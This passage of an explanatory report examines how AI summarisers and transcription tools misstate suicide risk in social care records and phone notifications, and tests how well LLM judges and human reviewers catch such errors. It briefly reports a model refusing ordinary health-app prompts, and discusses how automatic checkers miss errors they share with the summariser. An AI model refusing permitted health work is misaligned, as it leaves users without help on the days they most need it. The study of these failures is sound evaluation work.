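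Parker also suggests that these tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. This is plausible, since the interviewers who wrote their own reports in the Berlin study also made mistakes. The Institute's interviews can't show whether it is true because nobody compared the two kinds of notes with the conversations. The interviews also took place before the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), its non-statutory guidance for England, in November, so practice may have changed since.

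### From speech to transcript to summary

A spoken disclosure usually goes through two programs before anyone reads a summary of it. A speech recogniser first chooses the words that best fit the sound. A language model then writes the summary from those words. In symbols, if A is the audio, W a possible transcript and Y the summary, the tool first finds

Ŵ = the W with the highest P(W | A)

and then generates Y from P(Y | Ŵ). The second step depends on the audio only through Ŵ. If the recogniser was unsure whether it heard "can" or "can't", the language model receives one of them with no sign of the doubt. It also receives no trace of a long silence or a shaking voice unless the transcript includes a note of it.

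Suppose a client says, "I'm not going to do anything stupid." If the speech recogniser drops "not", the transcript contains a threat, and a summary that reports an intention to self-harm is faithful to the transcript but wrong about the client. Suppose another client says, "I can't carry on with this job", and the recogniser gets every word right. If the summary shortens this to "feels unable to carry on", the summariser has introduced the error. A social worker can find the second error by reading the transcript, but needs the recording or a good memory of the conversation to find the first.

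CASCAIDr's digest mentions speech recognition mistakes with accents and dialects, and Bruff said the tools can also perform worse for people with speech impediments or a different first language. Speech recognition is also prone to garbling the names of medicines, as it did with an antidepressant in the Berlin interviews. A language model can sometimes correct such an error from context, but it may instead substitute a real medicine that the person doesn't take.

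Some social workers use only the transcript and write their own reports. Others don't record the client, and dictate or type notes into the tool after the visit. The tool then summarises the social worker's account of what the client said. A summary can be faithful to that account and still repeat the social worker's mistakes, and there is no recording to check it against.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, argued in the CELCIS webinar that a transcription tool is essentially a Dictaphone and a typist. He said the council uses the tool only to transcribe, not to analyse. Staff in the council's pilot reported saving up to nine hours a week on average, and Morgan considers the new records more detailed and accurate than the old ones.

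The comparison with a typist fits the transcript better than the summary. A typist who heard nothing about suicide would be unlikely to type that a client was suicidal. Magic Notes also generates a summary and suggested actions, using prompts agreed with each council, according to Community Care. An evaluation that Beam itself commissioned found that practitioners worried about inaccuracies and assumptions in the output, and that the output sometimes took a long time to edit.

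Social Work Today reports that the false statement about suicidal ideation appeared in a summary, but the published accounts don't establish whether the transcript was already wrong. The speech recogniser may have mistranscribed a phrase. The language model may have treated a figure of speech as literal, or inferred suicidal thoughts from low mood because the two often appear together in written records. If the prompt asked for a section on risk, the model may have written something just to fill it, as LLaMA 2 may have done for Song and colleagues.

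These explanations call for different remedies. Better microphones would help with misheard words. If the prompt invites an answer, the form could include "not discussed" as an entry separate from "denied". A council would have to keep the recording, transcript and first draft whenever someone reports a serious error to find out which remedy is needed.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple introduced notification summaries to the iPhone in October 2024, with iOS 18.1. The feature condenses a long notification, or several from the same app, into a line or two on the lock screen. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, believed that a small language model, with about three billion parameters, writes the summaries on the device. Summarising on the device has the advantage that private messages needn't leave the phone.

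That month, according to TechSpot, someone shared a message from their mother along with Apple's summary of it. The mother had written that a hike "almost killed" her. The summary described this as "attempted suicide", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

The model may have made this error in two small steps. "Almost killed" describes a death that nearly happened, and "attempted" often describes something that nearly succeeded. But it was the hike that nearly killed her, and once the summary drops the hike as the cause, the mother is the only person left in the sentence. The summary therefore contradicts the original by making her responsible for something that happened to her, and only figuratively.

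TechSpot collected similar errors. In one, someone wrote that a personal trainer had "killed" them, and the summary reported that the trainer had allegedly been killed and that someone needed to go to hospital. Gadget Hacks describes a summary that misread "killed" in praise of how the comedian Nikki Glaser hosted an awards show. The systems that Ferracane and colleagues tested also took jokes literally, but annotators, rather than the writers' families, read those summaries.

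Combining several notifications can cause other errors. The same report in the AI Incident Database mentions a home security camera alert whose summary seemed to show people surrounding the house. A summary could easily give that impression if several people visited separately and it left out when each one arrived. Android Authority blames the insistence on a single sentence, even for a 45-minute conversation between half a dozen people. If a friend sends a desperate message at midnight, then writes at eight that they have slept and feel better, a one-sentence summary may include only one of the messages or leave unclear which came last.

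News organisations soon complained too. In December 2024, Apple's feature condensed three BBC alerts into one notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Mangione, who was accused of shooting the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The other two items in the notification were accurate, which may have made the false one more believable. The BBC didn't publish the wording of its original alert, so outsiders can't trace the error. The feature may have made an attribution error by merging the suspect with the victim.

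Willison also mentions a summary of a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The summary stated that he had been arrested. Reporting a possible event as one that has happened is also among the most serious mistakes a summary can make about a suicide plan.

In January 2025, Apple turned off summaries for news apps in a test version of iOS and put the remaining summaries in italics to distinguish them from original notifications, according to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Notifications Summaries Were So Bad It’s Just Turning Them Off* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 861* dates the switch-off to 16 January but describes it as covering notification summaries in general. If Gizmodo is right, the feature that misread the mother's message stayed available for messages.

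Gadget Hacks reports that news summaries later returned with a red warning that they might be wrong. In November 2025, Apple's guide for Mac users still listed summaries of long or stacked notifications as an option. Italics and a warning show readers that software wrote the line, but not which words may be wrong. Newer models may interpret idioms better, but the changes Apple announced after the BBC's complaint concerned news and labelling.

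A person who gets an alarming summary of a text message can open the message in a second and usually see whether the risk is real, so an invented risk does less harm than it would in a council's file. A falsely reassuring summary is more dangerous, because it gives the recipient no reason to open the message soon.

### Why a filter on the message can't stop an invented risk

An obvious precaution is to tell the model not to summarise anything about self-harm. In August 2024, a Reddit user found some of Apple's instructions to its models in the system files of a test version of macOS, its computer operating system. MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) and Android Authority's *Hidden prompts reveal Apple Intelligence's not-so-secret recipe* (2024) published several. One, for drafting email replies, included "Do not hallucinate". Another, for making stories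 from photos, ruled out anything harmful, violent or sad.

Willison (2024) quoted an instruction from the same files that has a model label a request as safe or unsafe, with self-harm among the unsafe categories. The instruction applies to requests for pictures, so it isn't evidence that Apple checks messages for self-harm before summarising them.

Even a perfect filter on incoming messages wouldn't have prevented the summary about the hike. Such a filter withholds the summary when a message contains a statement of suicide risk. An invented risk appears only in the summary, so the message passes the filter and the error happens afterwards.

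The table shows what three kinds of filter would do if each could recognise a risk statement without fail.

| Message | Summary | Filter on the message | Filter on the summary | Comparison of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk | Withholds | Withholds | Passes |
| Risk | No risk | Withholds | Passes | Flags |
| No risk | Risk | Passes | Withholds | Flags |
| No risk | No risk | Passes | Passes | Passes |

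A filter on the message prevents one serious error, a calm summary of a dangerous message. The recipient sees the sender's own words instead, which is probably best when the recipient is a friend or relative. In a long queue of posts, however, a missing summary helps only if staff know that it may mean danger.

A crude filter that reacted to the word "killed" would have withheld the summary about the hike by accident, along with the summaries of the messages about the trainer and the comedian. Like a search for clinical terms, it would have missed "I can't see the point of carrying on". A more accurate filter would recognise the message about the hike as harmless, so it would not stop the model from misreading it.

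Of these methods, only comparing the message with the summary catches both invented and lost risks without flagging faithful summaries. But if the comparison program also takes "almost killed" literally, it will find a risk in both texts and report no difference. A yes-or-no label also doesn't record whose risk it is or when it arose. In the made-up post about the GP and the sister, a summary that attributed the sister's despair to the writer would pass, because both texts mention a risk.

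Filters can also hinder people who write about their health for good reasons. In *Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported that the model in a test version of iOS 27 refused prompts from a health app. The developer attributed the refusals to the model itself, not to Apple's separate safety filter. A reply described the same problem with a journaling app that had worked well on iOS 26, but it is weak evidence because it begins with "You could reply with", which suggests that a chatbot drafted it. If the problem is real, people who use such apps to track their moods may get no summary on the days they feel worst.

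### Posts on platforms and in search results

There appears to be no documented case of a social platform or search engine incorrectly summarising a user's post about their own mental health. Apple's summary of the mother's message comes closest, but she was complaining about a hike in a private message, and her family saw the error at once.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such errors don't occur. The writer of a post may never see the summary that a moderator or a stranger reads. A reader who notices an error may hesitate to report it publicly because that would draw attention to the writer. News organisations, by contrast, check how other companies present their headlines and have the means to complain.

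### Why the reports don't give an error rate

The social worker's account shows that these tools can invent suicidal thoughts, and the message about the hike shows that Apple's feature can too, but neither shows how often this happens.

The number of reports depends on several things besides the error rate:

reports = N × e × d × p

where N is the number of summaries, e the share with a given error, d the share of those errors that somebody notices, and p the share of noticed errors that somebody makes public. Suppose ten reports emerge from a million summaries. If people notice and publish 1% of the errors, the error rate is 1 in 1,000. If they notice and publish 0.1%, it is 1 in 100. The ten reports look the same in both cases.

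One case in 39 interviews doesn't mean that 1 in 39 summaries contains a false statement about suicide. If 30 of the interviewees had each produced 100 summaries, and had noticed every such error and mentioned it to the interviewers, the rate would be 1 in 3,000. Bruff said that the interviewees felt confident of catching errors, so none reported leaving any in their own records, although some had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' work.

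The conversations weren't typical either. According to CASCAIDr's digest, many social workers preferred to use the tools in meetings with other professionals, partly because of concerns about clients' mental health. Some told the Institute that they wouldn't record people with paranoia or schizophrenia, who might find it distressing. As a result, the tools had fewer chances to make errors with the disclosures that may be hardest to summarise.

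Public reports also favour errors that are funny or shocking, because those are the Apple summaries people share. TechSpot, for example, presented its collection as unintentional comedy. A summary that leaves out a frightening sentence is less likely to be shared. Both of the suicide-related errors that users caught in their own summaries were false alarms, whereas GPT-4's reports on the Berlin interviews left out far more than they added. Anyone who judged these products by news stories alone would probably worry too much about invented risks and too little about omitted ones.

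Estimating the error rate requires comparing a random sample of summaries with their sources. The sample must be large if the errors are rare. If 1 summary in 1,000 contained an invented statement about suicide, a check of 3,000 summaries would still find none about 5% of the time.

The British Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum claims, and staff check some of the summaries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that these checks found higher error rates than the pilot had. Subject experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. A sample that small can be informative if the total is large and the selection random, but it leaves nearly all the individual errors uncorrected.

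Those rates come from asylum claims, which differ from forum posts, so they don't carry over to mental health disclosures. The difference between the pilot and later use is still a warning to councils, many of which adopt transcription tools after a short trial. Councils mostly evaluate these tools by hours saved and assessments completed, which is why, according to Bruff, it is hard to say how often errors occur in care records.

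## Tests of automatic error checking

Comparing every summary with its source would catch risk statements that the model invented or left out, but staff at a busy helpline or forum can't reread all the sources. Software would have to do most of the comparing, and an early test of whether it could do so had discouraging results.

August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, had GPT-3 write plain-language summaries of ten research papers, in 120 short sections. One of the researchers checked every section and labelled 22 as containing invented content. Of these, nine added something false, three added something true and five reversed a finding. The paper doesn't classify the other five. In one reversal, the summary said that playing video games could lead to aggression, although in the study it did not.

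The researchers then tried two automatic scores. SummaQA has a program answer questions about the source using only the summary, and entity-level F1 compares the terms in a summary with those in a reference text. Neither score separated the 22 flawed sections from the other 98 (p = 0.97 and p = 0.12). The F1 result could still reflect a small real difference, of a little under half a standard deviation. Even if that difference is real and in the right direction, a flawed section would score below a sound one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

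Like ROUGE, both scores favoured shared wording. Many researchers now use language models as judges instead of such scores. They also use them in place of trained classifiers such as the FactCC scorer, which learned only the corrector's own kinds of error.

### Dated timelines from psychiatric records

*CliniCIRCA* (September 2026) includes one of the fullest tests of a model judge on psychiatric text. It describes a system that turns a hospital discharge note into a dated timeline and then into a chronological summary. The notes come from a Boston hospital and average 1,774 words. Every patient had a psychiatric diagnosis, but 23 of the 52 in the main test were in hospital mainly for a medical or surgical problem.

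Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro processes the note in three stages. It first splits the note into single facts, called events, and keeps every denial. It then gives each event one of four labels and, where it can, a date. Finally, it groups the events by date and writes them up as prose.

| Label | When the model should use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The event itself includes a date | A knee operation in 2011 |
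| Approximate | The date follows from the admission, discharge or birth date, or from another dated event | A suicide attempt five days before admission |
| Before admission | The event belongs to the patient's history and has no date | A history of depression |
| Indeterminate | Nothing in the note settles the timing | A scan that someone recommended "at some point" |

The labels let a summary leave an event's timing open, which is difficult with ordinary English tenses. A system for forum posts could use the date of the post instead of the admission date. It would then convert "two winters ago" to an approximate date and leave a diagnosis undated if the post gave no date for it.

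### Errors that the judge missed in the timelines

Annotators working with two psychiatric clinicians checked all 15,891 events against the notes and corrected 629, or about 4%. All but 21 of the errors concerned dates or labels. Seven of those 21 were unsupported additions, mostly details of medicines and laboratory results. In some of the others, the model had made an uncertain statement more definite or added "twice a day" to a medicine when the note gave no schedule.

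A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as judge. Because people checked every event whether or not the judge had flagged it, the comparison covers missed errors as well as false alarms. The judge reported 602 errors of timing and people found 608, but the two lists differ more than the totals suggest. The paper measures agreement on errors as

agreement = 2B / (J + P)

where J is the number of errors the judge reported, P the number people found, and B the number on both lists. For timing, agreement was 0.631, so B was about 380. (Another count in the paper implies about 400.) The judge therefore missed roughly a third of the real errors, and roughly a third of its own flags were wrong.

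In many of the errors that the judge missed, the model had given a fact from before the admission too specific a date or label. The judge passed 169 of the 175 errors of this kind. Most concerned medicines that patients already took at home. If a summary dates an antidepressant to the day of admission, a prescriber may think the patient has just started it and wait several weeks for it to work, when the patient has already taken it for a year without much benefit.

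When errors are rare, overall agreement mostly reflects the easy cases. One of the paper's measures of overall agreement is 0.97 out of 1, but a judge that flagged nothing would have matched people's judgments on 96% of the events.

The researchers had people, rather than the judge, check for unsupported additions, because any addition the judge missed would have entered the reference timelines. The test therefore provides no evidence about how well the judge would have detected an addition such as an invented medicine.

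### False alarms in the summaries

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 52 summaries from the corrected timelines. The judge flagged 262 errors in them, and people upheld 39, so the number of false alarms was

(262 − 39) / 52 ≈ 4.3 per summary

The false alarms were very unevenly spread. The judge flagged nothing in 34 summaries but raised 100 flags on another, and people upheld five of those flags. Without that summary, the average is 2.5.

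All but five of the 262 flags concerned dates, and the rules on dates were strict. A summary broke them if it mentioned the same date in two places instead of grouping the events, or if it merged an exact date with an approximate one. So even some of the 39 upheld errors may have been harmless to a reader.

The judge was much better at identifying which summaries to review. It flagged 18 of the 52 summaries, and 13 of those still had at least one flag after human review. A reviewer who opened only the flagged summaries would therefore have found an error in almost three out of four. *CliniCIRCA* recommends using the judge to sort summaries but warns against reporting its counts as error rates.

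Nothing in the appendices suggests that anyone counted the errors the judge missed. Reviewers saw a list of the judge's findings and could mark any of them as not a mistake. They could also compare the summary with the note and edit the summary, so they may have fixed other errors, but the agreement figures don't include any. Reviewers and the judge agreed on 47 of the 52 summaries. The five disagreements are the five summaries where reviewers rejected every flag, so the comparison includes no summary that the judge passed and reviewers found faulty.

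The judge may have missed nothing, since matching dates to a corrected list is easier than working them out from a hospital note. But a list of findings draws a reviewer's attention to the items on it, and the two clinicians who evaluated the summaries had also written the rules for those summaries. An independent search by people who hadn't seen the list would have been a better test.

Omissions didn't count against a summary. The summaries left out about half of the medical concepts in the notes, according to an automatic count. Much of this was deliberate, because the rules exclude laboratory results, allergies, a clinician's observations of the patient's mood during an examination, and earlier events that neither led to the admission nor affected treatment. Under the last rule, a summary could leave out a suicide attempt from three years ago and still receive full marks.

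### Mistakes that pass from timeline to summary

The judge compared each summary with its timeline and could consult the original note only to clarify unclear wording. If a summary repeats a mistake in its timeline, the two match, so the comparison gives the judge no reason to flag it.

If a note mentions a suicide attempt five years before admission and the timeline dates it to five days before, the summary will describe a recent attempt and pass the check, even though a summary with the correct date would fail. The check also misses omissions made in the first stage. If that stage leaves out a denial of suicidal thoughts, the denial is missing from both the timeline and the summary, and the judge must ignore anything that appears only in the note.

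In the main test, people had corrected the timelines first, so the summaries were based on nearly error-free material. Before correction, the timelines had about 12 errors each, and only two of the 52 had no timing errors. The researchers also generated 1,000 timelines to train smaller models, and nobody corrected these. A summary could match one of them exactly and still give the wrong dates for a patient's medicines.

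A test with planted errors also supports checking against the original. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a researcher added eight types of clinical error to the work of AI agents that use patient records. The LLM judges needed to see what the records system had returned to find errors that didn't show in the agent's final answer. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped little, and medical models weren't necessarily better judges than general ones.

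### Judges of clinical answers and chatbot replies

Frequent false alarms also occur outside hospital timelines. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a model judge rated 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while most clinicians rated only eight (6.7%) unsafe. The judge flagged all eight, but only 15% of its flags were correct. In a later set, which the researchers chose to include more unsafe answers, it flagged seven of eight. A second judge passed 98% of the safe answers it scored, but its set contained only one unsafe answer, too few to estimate how many it would miss.

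Some false alarms come from the instructions given to the automatic judge. *Beyond Literal Summarization* points out that a judge that treats every statement without a direct counterpart in the source as an error will also flag reasonable clinical inferences. Looser instructions reduce these false alarms but may cause the judge to miss additions the source doesn't support.

A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the research, warns that a GPT judge may miss errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise, and describes model judges as unreliable at finding invented facts in clinical summaries. In *CliniCIRCA*, both the writer and the judge were Gemini models, so a shared weakness could explain the 169 missed errors. The instructions could also explain them, since they allow the admission date for events that "resolve"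 to it, which could reasonably be read to include a list of medicines taken on arrival.

The evidence closest to personal disclosures comes from chatbot replies to people asking about mental health. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, collected several thousand replies and had clinicians, patients and carers label them. About 2.0% contained false or invented content and 3.7% left out something critical. Leading LLMs used as judges were right 52% of the time, and SAC3, a detection method from 2023, detected none of the false content and 16% of the omissions.

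Hussain and colleagues got better results by splitting the question into 15 narrower ones, such as whether a reply contained contradictions, doubtful names or cautious wording. A model gave a score for each, and an ordinary classifier trained on people's labels combined the scores. The classifier's F1 scores were 0.72 for false content and 0.64 for omissions, where 1 is perfect. These figures don't apply to summaries, because the judges had no source to compare the replies with, but a checker for summaries could use the same approach.

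### Separate scores for symptoms and severity

*LENS* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric that separates whether a text mentions a symptom from how severe it makes the symptom sound. Their system describes a person's mental state from phone and watch data, such as heart rate, sleep and movement, so it doesn't summarise anything the person wrote. The reference descriptions come from short questionnaires that 258 people with major depression answered several times a day.

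A model judge reads the reference and the generated text. For each of 14 categories, one of which is suicidal thoughts, it records whether each text mentions the symptom and rates the severity from 0 to 3. The first score, coverage, is the F1 score for mentioning symptoms:

coverage = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of symptoms present in both texts, FP the number only in the generated text, and FN the number only in the reference. The second score, severity alignment, is the average score of all symptoms that at least one of the texts mentions. A symptom scores 1 if the severities match, 0.75 if they differ by one step, 0.25 if by two, and 0 if they differ by three or if only one text mentions it.

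The system scored 0.80 for coverage (0.75 in another table in the paper) but only 0.60 for severity alignment. Thirteen mental health professionals found the same weakness, rating the descriptions 4.23 on a five-point scale for mentioning the symptoms but 2.61 for getting their severity right. The system named most symptoms but often misjudged how bad they were, a difference that averaging the two measures would have hidden.

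Even these separate scores can fail to show that a summary changed a statement about risk. For example, a reference might describe ten symptoms, including severe suicidal thoughts and severe fatigue, and a summary might change only one of them.

| Change in the summary | Coverage | Severity alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe fatigue becomes mild | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Severe suicidal thoughts become mild | 1.00 | 0.93 |
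| Suicidal thoughts disappear | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The first two summaries get identical scores, although only the second might lead a counsellor to delay a call. The third omits the most urgent fact in the text and still scores at least 0.90 on both measures. A checker for disclosures should therefore report the result for suicidal thoughts separately, without averaging.

The rubric also can't detect a lost denial. The judge gives a symptom 0 whether the text denies it or doesn't mention it, so dropping "I'm not suicidal" from a summary lowers neither score. The rubric doesn't record whose symptom it is either, so it can't capture attribution errors, one of the five types that psychiatrists found in rewritten notes. In Xu and colleagues' data, 91.3% of the answers about suicidal thoughts were "not at all", so a system that never mentioned suicide would usually be right on that item.

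### Care records with the gender changed

Some changes in emphasis can't be detected from a single summary, because each statement in it is true. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for them by comparing summaries of two versions of the same record. The records were social workers' descriptions of 617 older people's needs, from one London council. Rickman used the model Llama 3 to copy each one with only the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". A program then discarded pairs whose sentences didn't match in number and length.

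Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019. Since the two versions contained the same facts, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the summariser.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences by gender. Gemma showed the most, and its summaries of the men's versions were more explicit about illness and disability.

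| Count in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The men's summaries contained 8% more mental health terms, or about one extra term for every 14 summaries. The average difference is small, but it can matter a lot in a particular case. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned care under the Mental Health Act, the law that covers compulsory psychiatric treatment in England, while the woman's mentioned only that a specialist nurse managed her care. A duty worker choosing whom to visit first would probably choose the man.

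BART's totals for mental health terms didn't differ significantly between men and women, but its choice of words did. It used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women, and "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men. A test that counted only the totals would have missed these differences.

The differences seem to come mainly from omissions. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added one that wasn't in the record. A checker that looks for false statements would therefore pass nearly all of these summaries, including the one that left out the Mental Health Act.

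The experiment also exposed problems with automatic scores of tone. One program rated otherwise identical records differently depending on the person's gender, so Rickman excluded it. The scores from the two remaining programs were barely correlated (0.09), although both programs rated Gemma's summaries as more negative for men than for women.

There are several reasons for caution about the exact figures. The models are small and now old, and the records were short and described people with an average age of 82.5. Each model summarised each record several times, so the word counts aren't independent and the simple tests on them overstate the certainty. Rickman also had to remove records that mentioned domestic violence, where a person's gender may matter most. Nobody tested whether care workers made different decisions after reading the summaries. However, about 400 artificial records gave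 similar results, which makes it less likely that Gemma's pattern was specific to one council's files.

### How many summaries a reviewer must open

Suppose a checker reads N summaries and a reviewer opens only the ones it flags. Let r be the share of summaries with a serious error, s the share of those that the checker flags, and f the share of sound summaries that it flags by mistake. Then

summaries opened = N × [r × s + (1 − r) × f]

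summaries opened per error found = 1 + (1 − r) × f / (r × s)

The second formula depends heavily on r. When serious errors are rare, most summaries are sound, so even a small f produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

Nobody has measured r for summaries of disclosures, so the table uses 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with N at 10,000. The first checker is hypothetical and fairly good. The second flags as often as the judge that rated 44% of clinical answers unsafe. The third has the same low false alarm rate as the other judge in that study. Its s of 50% is a guess because the study couldn't measure s. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every serious error after opening the summary and its source.

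| Checker | Serious errors | Summaries opened | Errors found | Opened per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 90%, f = 10% | 100 | 1,080 | 90 | 12 |
| s = 90%, f = 10% | 10 | 1,008 | 9 | 112 |
| s = 100%, f = 40% | 100 | 4,060 | 100 | 41 |
| s = 100%, f = 40% | 10 | 4,006 | 10 | 401 |
| s = 50%, f = 2% | 100 | 248 | 50 | 5 |
| s = 50%, f = 2% | 10 | 205 | 5 | 41 |

If each comparison takes three minutes, a reviewer using the first checker needs about 50 hours to find nine of ten errors, compared with 500 hours to read everything. However, 111 of every 112 summaries the reviewer opens will be sound. The third checker reduces the work to about ten hours but misses half of the serious errors.

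An organisation can measure f during use because reviewers see every false alarm, but it can't measure s this way because nobody opens the summaries that the checker passes. With ten serious errors, the first checker passes 8,992 summaries, only one of which contains an error, so a small random check would almost certainly miss it.

Planting known errors, as in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, is a quicker way to estimate s. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, as they were for Goyal and Durrett's detectors. If a test with planted errors gave an s of 90% when the true value was 50%, the reviewer would open 1,004 summaries instead of the expected 1,008 and find five errors instead of nine. The workload would look almost the same, but four more people would have a seriously wrong summary that nobody had checked.

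## Human review and the rules that depend on it

An automatic checker only selects summaries for a person to review. The workload figures for such checkers were calculated on the assumption that the reviewer recognises every serious error. Experiments with doctors suggest that this assumption is far too optimistic.

### How many errors reviewers catch

In a 2025 experiment, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some containing errors the researchers had planted. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and about the same share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). If a reviewer of summaries did no better, and a checker flagged nine of ten serious errors, the reviewer would correct about three of them, unless the flags made the reviewer more careful.

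Reviewers seem to do better when they can see the source and are told to look for omissions. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags possible omissions and unsupported additions in medical summaries. Three clinicians read each source and its summary, highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary. They found 50.4% of the omissions, which Fox and colleagues consider an optimistic upper bound. All three found more omissions when they could see the system's flags, but a test with three people and benchmark documents can't show how much the flags would help in a clinic.

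A confident suggestion can mislead people even when they have the source in view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, although they could all see the image. Counsellors who have read accurate summaries for weeks are in a similar position when they first get a false one.

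A study at the New York hospital system NYU Langone suggests the same thing. The Becker's article *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-generated discharge summaries, but that senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The reduced editing had seemed to save time.

Clinicians may review AI drafts more actively in everyday work than in simulations. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 Dutch clinicians who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft for 58% of the messages but kept more than a tenth of its wording in fewer than half of those, so only about a quarter of all the replies kept that much of the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similar habits in other live pilots, where clinicians used few drafts and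 edited nearly all of those they used. But heavy editing doesn't prove that clinicians catch errors, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting and the tone and leave a wrong dose in place.

The best result for human review comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of note-taking software, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often produce odd sentences that stand out, but a summary that has lost "I'm not suicidal" still reads normally. The same paper warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

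These studies mostly concern general medicine. In the Dubai study of AI scribes in psychiatry, eight psychiatrists reviewed notes of their own simulated consultations, but nobody counted the errors they missed. The reviewers in all these studies had the source or their own knowledge of the patient or image. None of the experiments tested a relative, moderator or case manager who sees only the summary. Nobody measured the harm to such readers, whether a delayed call or a needless visit from the police, so it remains an inference from what a false summary would lead them to believe.

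### Why careful people miss errors

People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many people suspect that fluent writing makes it worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

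Lack of time is easier to quantify. The clinicians in the *CARE* experiment spent about eight seconds per source sentence on reading, highlighting and editing, with or without flags. If an average MentSum post has about 20 sentences, a proper check at that rate would take two minutes and forty seconds, and a moderator with 200 posts would need almost nine hours. In Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, a social worker describes the likely outcome: "when time is short, it's too easy to accept the answer given".

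*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated output, increases as the output gets harder to verify. People are therefore least likely to check summaries of long timelines, such as those with a hundred posts, even though these summaries save the most reading.

Even reviewers who take the time may disagree about what needs correcting. In *OmitEHR* (2026), which presents a system for finding omissions in hospital summaries, two experienced clinicians judged the same 250 candidate omissions. Of these, 141 were considered clinically meaningful by at least one clinician, but only 71 by both. If an organisation tells its staff to check for accuracy without saying which facts a summary must contain, a summary may include or omit a patient's denial of suicidal thoughts depending on who reviews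 it.

The official error rate depends just as much on the choice of standard. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard the AI reviewers applied.

### The advantage of having been there

A reviewer who took part in the conversation can often catch errors that a stranger cannot. Fox and colleagues report that two of the three scribes in that audit recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor on the call would know that no examination had taken place, but the finding would look ordinary to a colleague who opened the note a month later.

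The social worker who removed the false statement about suicidal thoughts had the same advantage, as did the staff in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics. Of the staff surveyed, 47% reported invented content, including medicines and allergies nobody had discussed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 44% of those who used an AI scribe found errors in 10–30% of its notes. They also reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, when a tool can most easily attribute one person's words to another.

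These surveys can't show how many errors got through. The advantage of having heard the conversation also fades with time, and the tool itself may reduce it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the charity CARE (unrelated to the error-flagging system of the same name), Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers argues that writing helps social workers make sense of what they have heard. Someone who skims a finished draft may remember the conversation less well than someone who wrote the summary themselves.

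Only the writer of a forum post has this kind of knowledge. A moderator can compare the summary with the post but can't tell whether "she" was the mother or the sister if the post leaves it unclear.

### What NHS England requires

The official rules in England rely heavily on the professional who was present. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* covers data protection and records, and Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported its publication on 2 April. The guidance makes the user of the tool "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters a person's record. The user must check every output soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any errors before the text goes into the record. Professionals may also decide not to use a scribe for a highly sensitive conversation.

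Staff must tell patients about the tool at the start of the session. Patients don't have to give explicit consent, but those who object can have the appointment without it.

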